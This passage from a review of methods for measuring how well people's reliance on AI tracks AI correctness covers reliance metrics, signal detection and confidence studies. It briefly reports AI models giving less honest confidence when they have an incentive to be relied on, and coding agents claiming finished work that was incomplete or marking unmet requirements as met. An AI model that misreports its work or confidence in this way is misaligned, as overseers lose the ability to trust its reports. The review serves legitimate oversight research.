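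### What the studies reported

Most studies reported several metrics. The table shows how many studies used each metric and the metric's value for the person in the example. The formulas for agreement, switching and accuracy after disagreement follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's misjudgment of their own competence affects reliance.

| Metric | Formula | Studies | Example |
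|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final answers / all questions | 16 | 80% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 13 | 75% |
| RAIR | Switches to correct advice / wrong first answers that met correct advice | 10 | 75% |
| RSR | Correct answers kept / correct first answers that met wrong advice | 9 | 37.5% |
| Underreliance | Correct advice rejected / all correct advice | 8 | 6% |
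| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's / all questions | 8 | 90% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 8 | 70% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final answers after a disagreement / initial disagreements | 5 | 60% |

The appendix to the review defines overreliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that definition, the person in the example has an overreliance of 25% instead of 75%. Comparing "overreliance" across papers therefore requires checking how each paper calculated it.

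The agreement fraction of 90% comes largely from the 200 questions on which the person's first answer already matched the AI's. Someone who ignored the AI would still score 67%.

Accuracy also depends on the AI as well as the person. Suppose the AI improves and is now right on 90 of the 100 disagreements, while the person responds to correct and incorrect advice just as before. Accuracy after disagreement rises from 60% to 71%, though the person's judgment has not improved. In a two-option task, if *s* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the relationship is

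accuracy after disagreement = s × RAIR + (1 − s) × RSR

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead a designer testing explanations. In its hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half of its advice at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and all the advice they reject is correct. A designer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally good, even though people are excellent at choosing which advice to follow with the first and as bad as possible with the second.

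Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance that can be calculated without a person's first answer. It places the person's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible result at their acceptance rate, to 1, the best possible. Someone who accepts 80% of the coding agent's changes can decide correctly on between 60% and 100% of them. The developer decides correctly on 75%, so she scores 0.375. The score for accepting changes at random depends on the acceptance rate. With this agent, a reviewer who accepts 80% of changes at random scores 0.2, and one who accepts half of them at random scores 0.5. The Peirce skill score is 0 for both, which makes it safer for comparing reviewers who accept different amounts.

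### Converting RAIR and RSR into d′

In a two-option task, a person who disagrees with the AI must be right when the AI is wrong, and wrong when the AI is right. RAIR is therefore the hit rate among initial disagreements: it is how often people follow the AI when its contradicting advice is correct. The false-alarm rate is how often they follow it when that advice is wrong, which is 1 − RSR. The formulas from signal detection theory then apply directly:

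d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

A d′ of 0.36 means the person in the example is slightly better than chance at recognising when to give way, and a c of −0.50 means they lean towards giving way.

The conversion changes how we should read the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two metrics. They had 200 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

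| Condition | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Participants who saw only the verdict could hardly tell correct advice from incorrect advice (d′ = 0.04). They had a high RSR, 72%, because they rarely changed their minds, which also explains their low RAIR. Even when the advice was right, they kept their own answer about 70% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the RSR as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

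With highlighting, RAIR rose by 9 percentage points, while RSR did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the explanations had done more than make people follow the AI more often. The conversion suggests that people became both somewhat more discerning and somewhat more willing to switch. But each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase in d′ could well be due to chance. The d′ values also come from group averages. Each participant had only about four disagreements of each kind, too few for a useful individual estimate.

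Berger and colleagues report figures from a much larger dataset collection, with more than 41,000 decisions across 10 datasets. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was correct (RAIR) and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong (RSR). These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people could tell good advice from bad to some extent but leaned strongly towards their own first answer. Much of the 80% RSR, which would look impressive by itself, comes from that leaning.

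Anyone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100%, and anyone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100%, so the two should always be reported together. The conversion is most useful when an intervention raises one and lowers the other, because it can show whether people have become better judges or have only moved their threshold.

### Why the conversion fails with more than two options

When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. RAIR is still the hit rate, because whenever the AI is right and the person disagrees, the person must be wrong. But 1 − RSR is no longer the false-alarm rate, because RSR covers only cases where the person's first answer was right.

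A person might disagree with an AI on 100 four-option questions that the AI gets wrong. The person's first answer is right on 40 and wrong on 60. They follow the AI on 10 of the 40 and 36 of the 60, perhaps because they felt less sure of their wrong answers. Their RSR is 30/40, or 75%, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 46%, since they followed the AI's wrong advice in 10 + 36 cases. If their RAIR is 60%, the conversion gives a d′ of 0.93, while the actual hit and false-alarm rates give 0.35.

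Whether the extra 36 cases should count depends on the purpose. They didn't lower the person's score, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. But the person still failed to recognise wrong advice in those cases, so a measure of discrimination should include them.

Tasks with more than two options cause another problem. Someone whose correct answer the AI contradicts might switch to a third answer that is also wrong. This lowers RSR, though the person hasn't followed the AI. The traditional view has the same weakness if it classifies cases only by whether the advice and the final answer were right, because both can be wrong without being the same. Campagner and colleagues state that their eight patterns assume a decision with two outcomes, but according to the review's tables, six of the ten studies that reported RAIR included tasks with more than two options.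 Converting these studies' results into d′ would require the original data on who chose which answer.

### Questionnaires, weight of advice and influence

Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, so they can't replace any of these counts. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the questionnaire AI researchers use most, a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The scale's designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but the ratings fitted better with two separate factors. A single average over all 12 items could therefore give the same score to a person who is indifferent to an AI and one who is both impressed by it and wary of it.

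Schemmer and colleagues also asked their participants about trust. The average rating was 4.45 out of 7 for people who saw only the AI's verdict and 4.40 for those who also saw highlighted words. The questionnaire alone would not have shown the rise in RAIR from 30% to 39%.

Weight of advice is a behavioural measure for numerical answers:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

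If someone values a house at $300,000, sees an AI's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $325,000, they have moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. This is more informative than a record of switches because people can follow advice partway. The measure would also work for probabilities. But it doesn't show whether the advice was good, and for a yes-or-no answer it records only whether the person switched.

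Campagner and colleagues try to measure how much an AI changed people's decisions, and whether the changes were for the better. Their *influence index* takes how often a person's final answers agree with the AI's, adjusted for chance, and subtracts the same figure for the person's first answers. They applied it to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions by a reported 330 clinicians, although the groups they describe add up to 314.

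| Study | Clinicians | Agreement with the AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.00 | −0.59 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

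The MRI and X-ray studies show why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Clinicians agreed with the AI equally often in both, but they changed their decision in 6% of the MRI cases and 24% of the X-ray cases. Most of the agreement on MRI scans existed before the radiologists saw any advice. They were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI was right 80%.

The last column, *appropriate influence*, is harder to interpret. It compares the observed rate of appropriate reliance with the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect reliance, 0 for the chance rate and negative for anything worse than chance. When the person and the AI agreed from the start, Campagner and colleagues use the change in the person's confidence. A correct answer that the AI confirms counts as appropriate reliance only if the person becomes more confident, and a shared mistake counts only if they become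 less confident. The chance calculation assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall.

These rules penalise people whose confidence stays the same. On the MRI study's six-point confidence scale, a radiologist who was right, chose 6 and then saw the AI agree could not become more confident, so the case could never count as appropriate reliance. The value of −0.59 may partly reflect such cases. The self-anchoring bias of 6.94 is better evidence that the radiologists resisted correct advice, since it doesn't use confidence.

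These metrics track confidence only by whether it rises or falls. They don't measure whether people who say they are 90% sure are right 90% of the time.

### When nobody answers first

RAIR and RSR require the person's own answer, as do the reliance and discrimination losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, the switch fraction, weight of advice, the two odds ratios and the influence metrics. The developer doesn't write her own version of each change, so we can't calculate any of these metrics for any of the 1,000 changes.

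Even if she wrote her own version, it would be hard to say whether it "disagreed" with the agent's, because two correct changes can differ in every line. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these metrics mostly for classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and have hardly explored what should replace them for generative AI.

Defenders of RAIR and RSR reply that we need the first answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without it, we can't separate reliance on the AI from a result that would have happened anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it alone.

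The traditional view uses all 300 questions, which gives the person a hit rate of 225/240, a false-alarm rate of 45/60 and a d′ of 0.86. If the same person had never seen the advice, they would still have "accepted" 180 of the 240 correct answers and 20 of the 60 incorrect ones, because their own answers would have matched the AI's. Their d′ would then be 1.1, so they would appear to judge the advice better without seeing it than after reading it.

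This result is less absurd than it sounds, because solving a problem independently is a good way to test someone else's answer. But the defenders are right when the goal is to learn how *advice* affects people. First answers show that the person has a d′ of only 0.36 when the AI contradicts them.

The objection is weaker for delegated work. When the developer accepts the agent's change without checking it, she has no answer of her own that could happen to match it. She is relying on the agent, even if she would have written the same change herself, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate describe actual reliance.

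Requiring a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include one, and that people who give one may become anchored to it. Asking for first answers might partly explain why participants in Berger and colleagues' data leaned strongly towards them.

But the defenders are right that the forecast scores leave something out. The scores show how well people judge the agent's work, but not whether they should have delegated it. Two developers can have identical tables of counts, and so the same Brier score, d′ and relative economic value, even if one would have written 95% of the changes correctly without the agent and the other only 50%. Even relative economic value compares only ways of reviewing the agent's changes, and doesn't include the option of not using the agent.

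RAIR and RSR have the opposite limitation. They compare people's own answers with the AI's, but they give every switch the same weight. A switch made at 51% confidence counts the same as one made at 99%, and accepting a wrong diagnosis of cancer counts the same as accepting a wrong diagnosis of a cold.

A company with a coding agent can calculate the forecast scores, while a laboratory studying advice can often calculate both those and the appropriate-reliance metrics. The laboratory would only need to ask participants for a first answer, a final answer, and how likely they think the AI is to be right.

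| Metric | Data needed | Question answered | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Ratings of the AI | How do people feel about the AI? | What they do, and whether the AI was right |
| Agreement fraction | Advice and final answers | How often do final answers match the AI's? | Agreement that existed before the advice |
| Accuracy | Final answers and correct answers | How good are the decisions? | Whether the person or the AI deserves the credit |
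| Overreliance and underreliance | Advice, acceptance and correctness | How often do people accept wrong work and reject good work? | Coincidence, where people also have their own answer |
| Switch fraction and weight of advice | First answer, advice and final answer | How far does advice move people? | Whether they moved in the right direction |
| RAIR and RSR | First answer, advice, final answer and correctness | Do people give way when they should, and hold firm when they should? | Confidence, costs and cases in which both were wrong |
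| Automation bias and self-anchoring bias | Same as for RAIR and RSR | Which kind of mistake outweighs its correct counterpart? | Confidence and costs |
| Influence index | First answer, advice and final answer | Did the AI bring people closer to its own answers? | Whether that helped |
| Appropriate influence | First answer, advice, final answer, correctness and confidence before and after | Is reliance better than chance? | Appropriate reliance that leaves confidence unchanged |
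| d′ and c | Acceptance and correctness | Can people tell good work from bad, and which way do they lean? | Calibration, costs and how well they would do alone |
| Brier score and its components | Stated probabilities and correctness | Is confidence honest, and does it separate good work from bad? | What people do with their confidence, and how well they would do alone |
| Relative economic value | Acceptance, correctness and the costs of checks and errors | How much does the person's judgment save? | Calibration, and whether the agent was worth using |

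## What have studies found about how well people's trust tracks AI correctness?

Experiments on trust in AI score two kinds of belief. One is the belief that the AI is right, which the developer states when she gives a change an 80% chance of being correct. The other is a belief about the world that people hold after seeing the AI's advice, for example that a mole is cancerous. The first belief doesn't always determine the second, because somebody may sense that an AI's answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

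Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the first kind. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

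The researchers also measured each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which participants didn't see. This confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' confidence, which was not much better than guessing. The internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

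Participants were also worse calibrated than the models. On the exam questions, they mostly thought the AI was more accurate than it was. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of these right. Someone used to a more accurate AI would look overconfident on these questions.

The AUCs are also uncertain, though less so. The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, while the standard method it names gives half credit. If the analysis used the printed formula, the human AUCs are somewhat too low, because people repeat round numbers, which creates ties.

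### Longer explanations and better wording

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation (about 115 words for GPT-3.5).

People's confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. If the same is true of code, an agent that writes longer summaries will get more approvals without making its mistakes easier to find.

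Matching the wording of explanations to the model's own confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. The researchers tested this by keeping only the judgments from the second experiment in which the wording happened to suit the model's confidence, so no participant saw a matched set of explanations.

Even in this selection, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, the AI was right on 39% of those questions, compared with about 50% overall, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time, because even someone who knew the AI's answer was wrong still had to choose among three other options.

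### How well do models know when they are right?

An interface could display the model's confidence, so the quality of that confidence matters. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results for factual questions that models answer without tools such as web search. The AUCs were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. With an AUC of 0.71, the model could cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, but it would also withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them, and this share falls below 5% only if the AUC is at least 0.95. Our developer's AUC of 0.68 is just below the range for models.

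Models can also give their confidence in words or numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models, like people, are on average more confident than accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to rate 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best score. The benchmark describes its results as calibration, but the Brier score also rewards resolution and depends on how often the model is right.

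A model's stated confidence can track correctness less well when the model has an incentive to be relied on. *The Confidence Game* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence in its answers to maths questions when it was asked directly and when it played a game that gave it such an incentive. When it was asked directly, its confidence averaged 28.5 percentage points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In the game, the difference fell to 13.9 points, close to the developer's 11 points. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it. A confidence display that works well in testing may therefore mislead people once the model's incentives change.

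Coding agents have been even worse at judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success, either from the task alone or from the finished change.

| Model | Predicted success, finished change | Actual success | AUC, task alone | AUC, finished change |
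|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished change seemed to make discrimination slightly worse in all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task was.

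Telling the reviewing agent to hunt for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered confidence in good and bad changes almost equally. A simple statistical correction of the original probabilities calibrated them much better (an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for bug-hunting). For Claude Opus 4.5, bug-hunting lowered confidence more in bad changes than in good ones, and the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this too could be chance. Newer models have replaced all three and may judge themselves better.

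### Can people learn to read an AI's confidence?

People can learn to use an AI's stated confidence if it is informative and they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help people judge. After each of the 50 trials, they learned whether their judgment had been correct.

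One group saw an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy. In the first ten trials, that group accepted 72% of the AI's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. In the last ten, it accepted 90% and 18%. People whose AI was overconfident started by accepting 62% of its wrong answers but ended with almost the same rates as the first group, 92% and 19%. They had learned that when this AI reported 60% confidence, its answer was probably wrong.

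People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer. In a group whose AI worked this way, 44% of people still judged 60% or fewer of the later trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

This was an unusually easy signal to learn from. An ideal observer using the AI's confidence would have been right 97% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4 and an AUC above 0.99. Real models' confidence, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85, would be a much noisier signal.

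*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied what happens without feedback. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The advice came from a scripted "AI" that was right on half the puzzles. The experiment scored people's final answers, so it measured their beliefs about the puzzles, not about the AI.

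The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by only 2 after miscalibrated advice. But in forecast verification, calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. When a well-calibrated AI gives 20% confidence, it should be right one time in five, yet the researchers' definition would count each of those correct answers as miscalibrated. The experiment compares confidence labels that matched whether the advice was right with labels that did not, which is closer to discrimination.

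It does show how strongly people follow the label. The ratio for keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice, called conservatism bias here and self-anchoring bias elsewhere, was 0.53 when the label said high confidence and 5.96 when it said low. Automation bias, the ratio for wrong advice, was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low one. Both automation bias figures are below 1, so people usually kept a correct answer even when the wrong advice was labeled high confidence.

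Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, but people who simply believed the confidence label would produce the same pattern. Automation bias is 0.46 for both "high confidence" and "miscalibrated" because wrong advice given with high confidence is by definition miscalibrated. The puzzles also differed between the two kinds of advice, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

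### Copying an AI's caution

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices gave probabilities about blood cells. Before they saw the AI, they classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but their probabilities were far too extreme, with almost half at 10% or below or at 90% or above.

Murphy's formula shows how much this worsened their Brier scores. Half the cells were cancerous, so uncertainty was 0.25. In the group that later saw the AI's cautious original probabilities, reliability started at about 0.063 and resolution at 0.058, which gives a Brier score of roughly 0.255. They would have scored a slightly better 0.25 by saying "50%" every time. After they saw the AI's probabilities, their reliability was 0.041 and their resolution about 0.068, for a Brier score of roughly 0.223.

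People could have become less extreme either by moving all their probabilities towards 50% or by learning which cells to be less sure about. To distinguish the two, the researchers statistically removed any overall tendency to be too extreme. If people had learned to recognise the difficult cells, their corrected probabilities should have spread further apart than before. The spread increased only slightly, and no more than in the group that saw yes-or-no predictions with no information about the AI's uncertainty.

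So people seem to have adopted the AI's general level of caution without learning where to apply it. The well-calibrated version of the same probabilities probably didn't help because an AI this accurate should usually express high confidence, and the novices were already overconfident. Similarly, a cautious coding agent might make a developer's percentages better calibrated, but she still wouldn't know which changes to read.

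### When the AI contradicts people

The largest body of evidence concerns what people do when an AI disagrees with them. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets covering 1,229 people, including dermatologists examining skin lesions and online workers judging news headlines. The AIs made single predictions, and none was an agent. The datasets include people's decisions but not how likely they thought the AI was to be right.

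The AI was right in 77% of cases and contradicted the person in about a third of all cases. In those disagreements, people's RAIR and RSR convert to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, as calculated earlier.

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to AI advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations with recorded judgments, this beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues say advice did worse because people can't tell good advice from bad well enough and don't take enough of it.

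The pooled rates suggest that the second reason matters more. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Their d′ was therefore about 0.48, barely higher than that of people taking advice, but their c was about −0.31 rather than 0.63. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements. People taking advice ended up right in about 52% of them. Tie-breakers ended up right in about 62%, no more often than if they had always sided with the AI.

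Pooling hides large differences between tasks, though. In Lai and Tan's task with fake hotel reviews, the AI was much more accurate than people, who could have gained a lot by following it more often. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people leaned neither toward nor away from following the AI. Only better discrimination between correct and incorrect AI judgments would have helped them much, as in the reanalysis of the law-exam experiment. Across 16 further conditions in which the AI explained its judgment, neither discrimination (d′) nor bias (c) changed in a consistent direction.

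### Judging the work of agents

Experiments with agents are newer and much smaller. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology firm whether a web-searching agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They saw four of the answers in an existing interface that listed the agent's steps and screenshots, and the other four in a new one that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

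Participants were right 73% of the time with the old interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers with the old interface and all 24 with the new one. This difference of only two answers raised the Peirce skill score from 0.46 to 0.54.

Their confidence became less informative. With the old interface, it averaged 5.05 for answers they correctly accepted and 3.64 for those they wrongly accepted. With the new one, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. These averages come from very few judgments, but a plausible cause is that the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it hadn't met it.

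In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, also found that plausible-looking plans can lead people to trust an agent when they shouldn't.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the developer's situation. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

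Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants were rating the finished code, including their own corrections, so these ratings don't purely measure trust in the agent.

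Carelessness doesn't explain most of the failures, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

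Neither of these experiments asked for probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score for either. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) does report percentages for people solving problems with AI. On one problem, their confidence in their ability to verify the solution averaged 80.0%, but their accuracy was 47.8%. These averages can't show whether the people who got it right were more confident than those who got it wrong.

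### Similar discrimination, opposite leanings

Some of these studies report enough data to calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates, so their results can be compared on a common scale. The last two columns show the results of applying the equal-variance formulas to those rates.

| Study | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam questions | 86% | 78% | 0.3 | −0.9 |
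| Berger and colleagues, when the AI contradicted people | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Li and Steyvers, undistorted confidence, first ten trials | 72% | 48% | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Li and Steyvers, undistorted confidence, last ten trials | 90% | 18% | 2.20 | −0.18 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old interface | 92% | 46% | 1.49 | −0.64 |

Discrimination was poor in the two studies of people judging ordinary AI answers. It was much better among the 12 people checking a web agent, who had several minutes per answer and could look things up. It was best where feedback had taught people to read one very informative cue.

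The evidence on feedback is mixed, however. Feedback did not improve calibration in the older experiments that the blood-cell paper cites. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first round. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues see no sign of better calibration in this. But participants seem to have become better at checking while remaining highly confident, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy probably narrowed.

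The studies disagree most about whether people tend to accept or reject an AI's answers. People judging exam answers accepted most of what the AI told them, right or wrong, while those in the ten datasets mostly kept their own answers. One likely reason is that the first group knew little about the subjects and had not committed to an answer, while the second group's figures come only from cases where the AI contradicted a view they already held. The developer is more like the first group, because she sees the agent's change before writing her own.

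The same people can be overconfident in an AI and still underuse it. On the exam questions, participants overestimated the AI's accuracy, but they also overrode it too often, because their replacement answers were worse. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2, and would have got 52% and 47% by always following the AI.

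## What changes when the AI is an agent that works in many steps?

A rain forecast covers a fixed place and period. The forecaster can't influence the rain, must forecast on difficult days as well as easy ones, and soon learns whether it rained. The developer's 1,000 changes fitted this pattern because we assumed each was finished and either correct or incorrect. Real agents take many steps, people intervene along the way, and the result may be only partly correct.

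### What is each forecast about?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response, and each prompt set off around 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, so one session may involve 40 actions. The developer might approve some of those actions, a plan and the finished change, and makes a different prediction each time. A developer who approves a command predicts that it will do no harm, while one who accepts the finished change predicts that the code is correct.

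The right level of confidence also differs between a single action and the whole task. Suppose each of 40 actions independently has a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the task. The task then succeeds 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), so a developer who is 99% sure of each action and 67% sure of the result is calibrated about both. Real agents often repair their own mistakes, which makes it harder to convert one figure into the other.

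Developers who check an agent's code carefully may not check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often let at least one type of action through without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two habits are somewhat related, though, since developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to let destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action through without a close look.

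The finished task seems the best main unit to score, because it is what the company wants and its outcome is easiest to define. Some users would rather judge the work along the way. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced users surveyed preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. A company can also score milestones, plans and risky commands, but each needs its own table of counts.

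### What counts as correct?

Passing the tests is the most convenient definition of correct code, but a poor one. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the share may well be different now. Suppose 800 of our developer's 1,000 changes passed their tests and a maintainer would merge only half of those. Agent accuracy would be 80% if "correct" means passing the tests, and 40% if it also means that a maintainer would merge the change. Her average confidence of 81.5% would be close to the first figure but about twice the second.

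Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI notes that the tests in coding benchmarks are sometimes too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found valid work in only one. The agent's own report can't replace tests, since 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

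Much agent work is partly right. In Anthropic's data, sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in at least partial success 91% to 92% of the time. They reached "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time. Some of that gap reflects missing evidence rather than failure, but a score would depend heavily on which definition of success the company chose.

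The Brier score can handle partial success if the developer forecasts it directly. METR's maintainers rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. For an outcome like this, the developer gets the best expected score by stating the average she expects. If a change is equally likely to be complete or 60% complete, her best forecast of progress is 80%. The chance that the change is complete is only 50%, so the company has to specify which number it wants. Hit rates and d′ need a yes-or-no outcome, for which "could be merged without further work" is a reasonable choice.

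Even then, reviewers will disagree. METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68%. Their average progress rating for these patches was about 90%, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Meteorologists have a similar problem with faulty measurements. *Forecast verification* says they mostly ignore it, which works as long as observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors.

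In code reviews, the labels that record whether a change was correct may be wrong. Suppose a reviewer mislabels a random 10% of the changes a developer rated. Of the changes the developer rated at 95%, 90% are really correct, but only 82% are labeled correct (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Her reliability term worsens from 0.0051 to 0.0135, and her resolution falls from 0.0119 to 0.0076. She looks more overconfident and less able to tell correct changes from incorrect ones, although her forecasts are the same.

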